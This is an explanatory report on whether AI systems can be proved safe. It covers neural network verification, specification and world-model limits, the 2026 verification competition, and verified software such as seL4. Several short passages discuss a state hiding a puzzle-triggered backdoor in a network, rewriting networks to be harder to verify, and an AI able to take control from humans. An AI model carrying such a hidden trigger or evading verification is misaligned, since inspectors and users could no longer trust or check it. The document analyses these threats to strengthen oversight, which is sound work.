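A network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so the construction also has to force each input x to be exactly 0 or 1. Requiring max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) to equal 0.5 does this. Katz and colleagues print a different expression for this step, which also allows values such as 0.5, but the theorem holds with the expression above.

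The obvious way to verify a ReLU network is to check every combination of its units' two cases, passing a value on or blocking it. A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units. They could do this because many units don't need both cases checked. For example, if the allowed inputs keep a unit's weighted sum between 2 and 5, the unit always passes the value on. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the method also delays splitting the other units into cases for as long as it can. It may still take exponential time in the worst case, but it often finishes much sooner.

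NP-completeness is therefore weak evidence about how hard any particular network is to verify. A developer may be able to design one that is easy. But success with 300 units gives little reason to think the tools would work on a language model with many billions of weights, and only experiments can show how large a network they can verify.

The result is more troubling when the developer is an adversary, who can choose a hard case on purpose. A state could build a difficult puzzle into a network so that it misbehaves only when someone enters the solution. If an inspecting state required developers to prove that their networks contain no violations, even an honest developer might be unable to produce a proof that anyone could check. A violation always has a short proof, namely the input that triggers it, but most computer scientists believe that some networks without violations have no short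 proof that they are free of them.

### Stating what the system must not do

In one property that Katz and colleagues tested, the network must give "strong right" the best score of all its possible instructions when another aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left. This is a precise relation between the network's numerical inputs and outputs, but it doesn't cover whether the aircraft collide. They still could if a sensor mismeasured the distance or the pilot turned too late.

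The specification gap is much smaller for a requirement such as "this program never writes to memory address A". In full, the requirement is that no instruction in any run stores a value at A. Every term refers to the machine's own state, so a monitor could check whether an instruction breaks the rule before it runs, without information about anyone's intentions or future events.

A specification for "causes no harm" has to define which alternative counts, because we usually judge harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If an AI system recommends an amputation that saves a patient's life, the patient is worse off than with a healthy leg but better off than dead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

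One option is to require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. This avoids having to predict what happens in the world, but checking it requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data often fits several different goals equally well. For example, someone who always picks tea over coffee might like it slightly more or much more, and the difference matters if a robot has to decide how much risk to take to fetch tea.

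Defenders of the framework reasonably reply that many useful requirements don't mention harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a program translated into a safer language without changing its behaviour, and a data centre that stays within a legal cap on computing. They also expect AI to help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate versions differ so that people can decide which one they meant.

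That reply works for narrow requirements, including some that an agreement between states might contain. It helps little with the broad requirements that motivate much of the work on AI safety. AI can show people where two definitions of harm differ, but people still have to choose one, and nobody can prove that they chose well.

### Modelling the world

A requirement about outcomes also needs a world model, and critics doubt that anyone can build one accurate enough to support a guarantee. They argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for most of the serious threats from AI, nobody has the rules needed to represent the world as such a system or the measurements those rules would require.

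Suppose a proof has to show that a newly designed virus won't hurt people. A full prediction would require simulating how the virus interacts with a human body, perhaps over years. In 2022, researchers led from the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single cell with a minimal genome. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need accurate data about its starting state. Scientists at Google and Harvard needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole.

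People's choices are harder still to predict, and even an entirely digital world can be too large to model. A program might send ordinary-looking queries to somebody else's database and trigger an unknown bug. To prove that it never does this, a verifier would need a model of every system the program might contact.

Proponents such as Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics appears completely accurate for the conditions in which today's AI systems operate, and that scientists could build up from it in layers, as they already do when they treat fluids as molecules and molecules as atoms. But knowing the laws of physics doesn't make the calculation feasible. Engineers usually move between layers using approximations that suit one application, and check them by experiment. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that even with a perfect theory of physics, we couldn't determine whether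 a molecule is toxic without information about human cells.

Another reply is that the critics have the wrong proof in mind, because a DNA synthesiser can be made safer without simulating a virus. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the manufacturer would only have to prove that the machine never makes anything else. The verifier would then compare strings of letters and could ignore biology. This is probably the best answer to the critics, but it concedes their main point, because the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, including every new one that researchers wanted to make.

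Dalrymple and colleagues make a bolder argument about the most dangerous systems. An AI that could take control from humans would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so it would need to predict the world well. If such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. The argument seems weak, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to bound the results of every action it approves. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in its weights in a form that no verifier could use. Even a good enough model would come too late if it became available only with the dangerous system.

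The objection is much weaker where engineers control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people already write adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers. A drug pump might also be modelled adequately if its designers account for differences between patients. Critics have a much stronger case on new pathogens, political persuasion, or an AI agent with access to the whole internet.

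Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not call for provably safe AI, even though their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They explain why on the book's website, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people writing it might be wrong about how the world works.

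Physical effects can violate even a requirement that a memory cell stay unchanged. In an attack called rowhammer, a program repeatedly changes the cells on either side of a protected cell until electrical interference alters the protected cell too. A proof that the program never writes to that cell would still be valid, even though the cell's contents had changed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a proof probably wouldn't be worth the effort, because society should take justified risks. They compare the danger from superintelligence to a car heading for a cliff, where the driver needs to stop and the quality of the seatbelts doesn't matter. They don't regard the danger as a small risk left over after careful engineering.

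Rowhammer shows that a proof can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but a proof is still useful. If it rules out every ordinary way of writing to a memory cell, an attacker has to find a physical flaw, and engineers can concentrate on looking for such flaws.

### Settling for a probability

Some researchers have responded to these limits by giving up on certainty. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is about robots, self-driving cars and other machines that AI controls. The researchers say that proving such a machine safe in every scenario would be ideal but is impractical, because complex surroundings produce too many scenarios and large AI models are too hard to analyse. To their knowledge, nobody can prove that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads.

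They propose proving a limit on the failure rate instead:

S, Env ⊨ E[f(x)] < θ.

Here S is the system, Env its environment and x a scenario. The function f(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't, so its average, E[f(x)], is the failure rate. The threshold θ depends on the use. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite one failure per billion flight hours, and for robots that handle objects, one per 10,000 items. The proof that bounded the patient's drug level in the pump example was of this type.

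He and colleagues claim that this approach is as reliable as a proof about every scenario and almost as feasible as testing in simulation. That looks optimistic. By the same arithmetic as for the self-driving car, showing with 95 percent confidence that an aircraft meets its threshold would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation or analysis of the design. The result would then depend on whether scenarios are as common in the model as in reality, the same problem He and colleagues identify in ordinary simulated testing.

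They would treat people who react to the system, such as drivers who cut in front of a cautious car, as adversarial, and assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable given the law and expert knowledge. But they exclude malware and attacks on hardware. An inspecting state couldn't exclude these attacks, because the attacker might be the operator it is inspecting.

### Proving each answer instead of the model

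Proving that a single answer is right is sometimes easier than proving that a model always gives right answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to prove their individual answers. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier, which is a fixed, hand-written program, that the answer is correct. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects.

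Their experiment used greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the model can prove it by supplying the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 divides the left-hand side, so it must also divide 6. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 6. If the model had output 3 instead, no pair of whole numbers would have made the equation true, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

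The verifier's soundness is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that for every question and every wrong answer, the chance that the verifier accepts is at most a small number s, even if the model has unlimited computing power and full access to the verifier's design. The model's ability to prove its answers is measured only on average, over questions drawn from some distribution. If the model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of these questions, at least a fraction β − s of its answers to them are correct.

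Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Without proofs, it gave the right answer 99.8 percent of the time. When they trained it on examples of accepted proofs, it proved 60.3 percent of its answers. They then trained it further, rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted, and this rose to 78.3 percent. The best method added intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples. The model trained this way was right 98.6 percent of the time and proved its answer in 96 percent of cases.

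In about 26 of every 1,000 cases, the best model had the right answer but couldn't prove it. A user who accepted only proved answers would lose those correct answers but would never accept a wrong one, because s is zero for this problem. If the questions changed, the model might fail to prove most of its answers, but the user would notice. That is much better than the model giving wrong answers that look right. However, an ordinary program can easily find greatest common divisors without a language model, so the experiment demonstrates the method on a problem that doesn't require it.

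In theory, self-proving models could handle very hard problems. Any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, though producing the proof may take an enormous amount of computation. But the specification gap remains, because nobody can write the verifier without first defining the right answer. That definition exists for a problem like finding the greatest common divisor, but not for judging whether advice is harmless. Amit and colleagues also have to train a separate model for each kind of problem.

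*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) proposes training a second network to act as the verifier. This might cover questions for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but a worst-case guarantee would then require a proof about the second network. A person could act as the verifier instead, but people make mistakes, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much of the work on checking models' outputs assumes a checker who makes none.

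A correct answer can also be dangerous, so an inspecting state could not rely on a proof of correctness alone. A proof that a chemical recipe works, for example, would make the recipe more useful to a poisoner. A proof of correctness does not identify the model that produced the answer either. *Neural Interactive Proofs* distinguishes such a proof from a "proof of inference", which shows that an output came from a given model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that research on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved that computations ran correctly and has seldom established statistical guarantees about the models themselves.

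### Which proofs each objection affects

NP-completeness makes proofs about a model's weights difficult. Rice's theorem hardly affects them, because a single pass through a network always ends, but it becomes relevant if the model can write and run its own programs. Specifying what to prove is also difficult. A relation between input and output numbers can be a useful specification for a collision-avoidance network, but for a language model it is hard to find one that is both easy to state and worth proving.

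The main obstacles to proofs about outcomes in the world are the specification gap and the world model. Faster computers and better theorem provers wouldn't remove them, because they wouldn't provide missing facts about human cells or a definition of harm. Switching to probabilities helps with failures that are rare and well understood, but not if the model leaves out how the failure happens.

The software around a model is the most promising target for proof. Programmers can write a gatekeeper, a login system or a limit on computing so that a proof exists, and can state the requirement in terms of the machine's own state. The proof still depends on the hardware behaving as assumed, and rowhammer shows that it may not. An inspecting state also needs evidence that the machine runs the software in the proof. Even so, theory gives far more reason to hope for a proof of what a machine will let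 an AI system do than for a proof that the system itself is harmless.

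## Proofs about trained neural networks

Neural network verification means proving that a network with particular learned weights meets a specification. The problem is NP-complete, but that doesn't establish how often real networks are hard to verify. Researchers have measured this in a yearly competition since 2020. The largest network in the 2026 round had about 10,000 times as many weights as the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. But most proofs about large networks concern small changes to an image, and progress on language models has been much slower.

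### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum and otherwise output zero, and it subtracts one from the other:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The claim to prove is that y never falls below −0.5.

The quickest method tracks the range of each number separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y that these ranges allow is 0 − 1 = −1, so the proof fails. But no input produces −1, because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when the first input is 1. These interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same inputs.

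A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y is never negative, which is more than the claim requires.

The verifier didn't have to split on h₁, because x₁ + x₂ can't be negative. It may need to split only on undecided units, whose sums could have either sign. Each of these can double the number of cases to check. Adding ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the network could bring the number to four, and another undecided unit could bring it to eight.

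### Straight-line bounds and fewer splits

The best tools avoid most of these splits by using better bounds. In the example, the sum going into h₂ lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, a ReLU's output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5.

This proves the claim without any split, because the formula tracks how both units depend on the inputs. The formula isn't precise enough to prove that y is at least −0.1, which is also true, so the verifier would still have to split to prove that.

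Bound propagation applies this idea throughout a network, and branch and bound adds splits where the bounds are too weak. The leading tool that combines them is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which its developers describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The tool first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they don't settle the claim, it splits on an undecided unit and calculates new bounds for each half. It sets aside any half where these bounds prove the claim and splits the others again. The number of cases can still double at each step, but the tool often settles most of them early.

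The Greek letters stand for numbers that the tool adjusts to improve its bounds. Any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an undecided ReLU, so the tool searches for the slopes that give the best final result.

The β handles the conditions that splits add. Suppose the tool needs a lower bound on x₁ − x₂ in the case where x₁ is at least x₂. The best bound is 0, but a calculation over the full range of inputs gives −1. The tool can subtract β(x₁ − x₂), where β is zero or positive. The subtracted amount is never negative in this case, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one. With β = 1, the new expression is always 0, and the bound improves from −1 to 0. Graphics chips can do many such calculations at once.

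If the tool completes a proof, the property holds for every input in the stated region, including any that an attacker might choose. For an image classifier, that region usually contains only images very close to one original. A typical property is that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. If the tool runs out of time, the property may be true or false.

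### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can work on much larger networks than bound propagation because it only needs to run the network, while bound propagation has to follow the calculation inside it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out a widely used version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Suppose a network has to recognise a road sign. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and has the network label each copy. It then outputs the most common label. If the network would label a share p of all possible noisy copies "stop", and p is above one half, the vote still comes out as "stop" for every image within a distance

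R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The bound works because a slightly different image produces mostly the same noisy copies with similar probabilities, so a small change can't turn a vote of 99 percent into a minority.

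The system can't check every noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. If the network labels all 1,000 random copies in a sample "stop", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence. With σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of about 0.62. If the sample is 100,000 copies and the network labels them all "stop", the radius increases only to about 0.95.

The result covers every image within the radius, with a small chance of error because the random sample may have been misleading. It applies to the voting system rather than the original network, so an operator who left out the noise and the vote would lose the guarantee. An inspecting state would have to choose the random noise itself, because an operator could otherwise pick 1,000 favourable copies.

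*Science of Safe AI* objects that researchers often study small, mathematically convenient changes to pixels, while real cameras encounter rain, fog and people who alter the scene. This criticism also applies to bound propagation. A sticker on a road sign might change a few pixels by a lot, which puts the image far outside the certified neighbourhood.

### What the tools achieved in 2026

In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers that cost about the same to rent. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool had to prove the property or find a counterexample. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

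The main track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 tasks and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the task sets.

| Networks | Weights | Property | Time limit per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable across a band of possible states. | Under 30 seconds on average | 80 of 80 |
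| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variations on a sentence keep the same label. | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule across whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small transformers that classify images | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label. | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
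| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change the label. | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all of the pixels don't change the label. | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft networks show how much the tools have improved. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 tasks in under two minutes each, though they also ran on better hardware. Four tools solved all 100 logic puzzles that were encoded as networks with a construction like the one in the NP-completeness proof.

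The overall score of 94 percent may overstate how well the tools would do elsewhere. Almost a third of the tasks involved the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's score falls to 91 percent. Participants also voted on which task sets to include in the main track. But some sets were deliberately hard. One contained 60 tasks on recent image classifiers, including some that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. It solved 38 of the 60.

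The properties also tend to be narrower for the larger networks. The aircraft and drone proofs each cover many different situations, while a proof about VGG16 covers small changes to one photograph. The drone proof includes a world model, but this is only another small network that researchers trained to imitate how a drone moves.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it with verification in mind. Singh and Chawla, in *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, argue for using formal methods to guide training as well as to check the result. Training this way can reduce accuracy, as an example in the competition report shows. One network trained for verification labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and for 66 percent α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct under any change to the pixels within a small limit. When the limit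 for each pixel was four times as large, a network of the same design labelled 57.2 percent of images correctly, and the tool could prove that the label stayed correct for 35.5 percent.

A developer could also make a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a tool that does this by rewriting a network so that more of its units are undecided. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 tasks in a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, none with more than 625,000 weights. It's unclear whether verifiers would do as well on a much larger network that a government had spent years making hard to verify.

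### Trusting the answer

A counterexample is easy to check, but tools in the competition can report a property as proved without supplying a proof certificate. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal. Until tools supply them, an inspecting state can't rely on a verification result that its rival reports. It would need to run a verifier it trusts on the actual weights, which the rival may refuse to hand over.

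The tools do make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner received one, on a set of tasks that its own team had designed to detect false results from verifiers.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks on the small image transformers, 77 more than the winner. But that set leaves out most images with a known counterexample, so a verifier that wrongly answered "proved" would rarely be caught. Because ACT also received ten penalties on other tasks, its perfect score is weak evidence of progress on transformers.

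Some answers counted as proofs in the competition aren't proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs. If none violates the property, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Two tools from Vanderbilt University can use conformal prediction, which measures errors on a random sample and sets a margin that new cases will exceed with at most a chosen probability. This method works better on large networks, but the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

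The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks without a penalty. Its developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to write it in two months. If AI can produce verifiers this good so quickly, a lack of tools may not hold the field back for long. But an inspecting state would need a way to check software that no person wrote, and proof certificates would be a good one.

Rounding causes a further problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round the result of nearly every calculation. In a set of 50 tasks about cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN must have disagreed with each of them on at least one task. The rules allow such a disagreement when the counterexample violates the property by a margin small enough to come from rounding. Different chips can round differently, so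 an inspecting state would also want to know which hardware and software the proof assumes.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Verifiers like these need no explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such an explanation makes a proof shorter. They studied small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each transformer's task was to output the largest of several input numbers. It had a single layer and used only attention, which determines how much weight each part of the input gets.

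Suppose a transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, and a brute-force proof would run the network on all of them and count the correct answers. If someone works out that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof might only need to check that the larger number in each possible pair gets enough extra attention, and that the copying works. There are at most 4,096 pairs. Real proofs are more complicated, but they also save computation by using knowledge of how the network works.

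Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy, using proofs that relied to different degrees on an understanding of how the network works. They found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism shortens the proof. A more accurate explanation of the mechanism also gave a bound closer to the network's real accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and calculates a worst-case bound on the network's average performance over a given distribution of inputs. A bad explanation can make the bound weak but shouldn't make it false, so a rival state could supply the explanation. Because the bound is on an average, it offers little protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs.

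The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation describes the main pattern in a network's weights but leaves out small differences that follow no pattern. A worst-case proof must assume that these differences all push the answer in the wrong direction. If 100 differences can each shift the result by 0.1, the proof must allow for a total shift of 10, though random shifts of 0.1 would typically add up to about 1. In a large network, this allowance could easily make the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and estimating typical behaviour, but this would give up the worst-case guarantee, which is what an inspecting state wants most.

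Others have continued the work, including Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. *Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge how good an explanation of a network is, a more modest goal than certifying that an AI system is safe.

### Attempts on language models

Formal verification of language models is still at an early stage. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. Their search terms included "large language model" and "transformer", but they list language models as an opportunity for future research. They identify scaling to large and complex models as a persistent problem. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) say in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that existing approaches to verifying language models rely mainly on probing and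 testing.

Transformers are difficult to verify partly because attention uses softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is e^(s₁) divided by e^(s₁) + e^(s₂). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the true weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounded the top and bottom of the fraction separately would allow anything from about 0.07 to 3.7, even though a weight can't exceed 1. Errors like this grow as they pass through further layers. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) both aim to tighten the bounds, the first by optimising the softmax exactly.

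*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It checks whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text inside the model change slightly. The researchers tried this on 50 sampled inputs, with three sizes of change for each, and also tested BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model with 4.4 million weights.

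The method includes a safety factor to allow for errors in its approximations. A smaller factor had let through some false certificates. With a factor of 2, the researchers found none in 450 checks across the two models, but the share of cases certified at one size of change fell from 54 to 40 percent. Because they had to adjust the factor after testing, these certificates are weaker than a proof. Even if all the certificates are correct, they cover only inputs very close to the sampled ones. They give no bound for other prompts, or for a longer answer to the same prompt.

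Longer answers are hard to verify because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a single prompt has about 130 trillion possible three-token continuations. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, which systematically explores what a system can do, to a limited set of continuations. The results cover only the prompts and continuations within that limit, and a harmful answer could lie outside it.

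Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid exploring outputs one by one. They establish a mathematical correspondence between transformers and weighted automata, which are simpler machines that move between states and assign numbers to sequences of symbols. Computer scientists already have tools for analysing these automata, and the correspondence might let them apply those tools to the probabilities a language model assigns to text. The paper also identifies computational obstacles. This theoretical route to verification is still far from providing a guarantee about a deployed chatbot.

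### Size and meaning

Language models are harder to verify for reasons beyond their number of weights. VGG16 has slightly more weights than the version of GPT-2 above, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its tasks. The small transformers that classify images have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG16, yet the tool failed on 77 of their 200 tasks, even though their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The number of inputs that can vary also matters. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 tasks in another set from the competition, which included image generators with up to 68 million weights, some of them transformers. Only five input numbers could change in those tasks.

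Even so, these networks are far smaller than large language models. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a publicly downloadable language model with 405 billion weights. That is about 2,900 times as many as VGG16 and more than five million times as many as the image transformers on which the best verifier failed in over a third of tasks. Much faster tools or networks designed to be easy to verify might reduce this gap.

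Even if a verifier could handle 405 billion weights in a second, researchers would still need a better property to prove. For an image classifier, it's easy to state that a label must stay the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. The equivalent for text is much less useful, because a small enough change to the numbers that represent a word may not correspond to any other word. A proof that a model refuses a dangerous request under all such changes might therefore cover only one wording of the request. To rule out dangerous assistance, a proof would have to cover every wording of every dangerous request. Dangerous assistance and deception also still lack precise definitions.

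Researchers tried to get closer to meaning with the competition's sentence classifiers. They took medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and generated variations on each by changing letters and words or by having a language model rephrase it. Another language model converted each variation into a list of numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained all the variations of a sentence. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

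These proofs cover every point in a box of numerical inputs, but a rephrased question might fall outside the box. They also don't cover the language model that converts sentences into those numbers. One suggested use for verified classifiers is to screen requests before they reach a larger AI system. These classifiers are small enough to verify, so they might work well for a company that wants to block dangerous requests, though a determined user could rephrase a request until it got through.

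## Proofs about software, including software written by AI

Proofs about ordinary software have a much stronger record than proofs about neural networks. Engineers have proved security properties of a working operating-system kernel and of aircraft software, and professional hackers have tried and failed to break the software. Until recently such proofs took experts years, so only small programs had them, but AI systems have begun to write them.

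### A kernel that keeps programs apart

An operating system's kernel controls everything else on the machine, so an attacker who takes it over can bypass every other protection. Researchers at the Australian laboratory NICTA built seL4, a very small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C code, together with a proof of its correctness.

seL4 separates programs by means of capabilities. A capability is a record that gives one program one kind of access, such as permission to read a particular block of memory. The kernel stores these records itself, so a program can't forge one. When a program asks to read or change something, the kernel looks for the matching capability and refuses if there isn't one.

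The team wrote a specification of how the kernel must respond to every request, then proved that the C code never behaves in a way the specification forbids. They later proved that the machine code preserves the meaning of the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If each description stands for the set of behaviours it permits, then

machine code ⊆ C code ⊆ specification.

Any rule that holds for every behaviour in the specification therefore holds for the machine code too. One such rule is that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. The team also proved that an operator can configure seL4 to divide a computer into partitions that don't interfere with each other.

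*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine more developing tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of code. The kernel is still fast, passing a message between two programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel of the same kind.

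The original proof assumes that the processor works as described, and that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. The proof about partitions also leaves out timing. A program that can't write to another partition's memory might still signal to a program there by changing how quickly that program runs. That would matter if one partition held a state's secret weights.

### Letting hackers attack the result

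DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme began by giving a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

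Researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved that the code was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that the quadcopter would discard any message that had the wrong format or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that arrived. After 16 months the quadcopter went back to the red team, who had another six weeks and all the source code. This time they couldn't break in by radio.

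For the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to create two partitions on one of the quadcopter's computers. One ran verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. The red team got full administrator control of the Linux partition, as if they had already broken in, and six weeks to do further damage. They couldn't get out of the partition. An attack in mid-flight destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter flew on normally. Boeing used a similar design on the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

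In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides the others to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area. Neither malware introduced by a corrupt maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could take the helicopter outside that area.

These results are impressive, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary checks on who was sending it commands might have stopped the first attack. The researchers also changed its hardware and rewrote most of its software. The attack from inside the Linux partition is better evidence, because the red team had already got past the outer defences and only the separation was left to stop them. Fisher and colleagues, who included DARPA staff, were reporting on a DARPA programme.

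The tests also excluded physical access to the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter, and the proof about messages wouldn't protect against someone who had stolen valid credentials.

### Bugs outside the proof

Testers have found bugs in verified software mostly in the parts that the proof doesn't cover, which is what we would expect if proofs work. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves the same way as the code it receives. In 2011 John Regehr reported that his random testing tool, Csmith, had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an early stage of the compiler that had no proof, and in its description of the hardware. Regehr's team used about six years of processor time to look for the kind of error that the proof ruled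 out and found none in CompCert, though every other compiler they tested had such errors.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar result for a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Its proofs are in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million test runs. But the tester found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. The tester also found a flaw that could stop the program working, which the specification hadn't ruled out.

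The small parts of systems that have proofs have a good record, but the amount of work proofs require has kept those parts small. At seL4's rate, proving a million lines of code correct would take about 1,100 person-years, and one estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide in 2006 at fewer than 5,000. Fisher and colleagues advised engineers to verify only the code that security depends on, and to write it together with its proof. They advised against verifying existing code, because its requirements are hard to recover and it was not designed to make proof easy.

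### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

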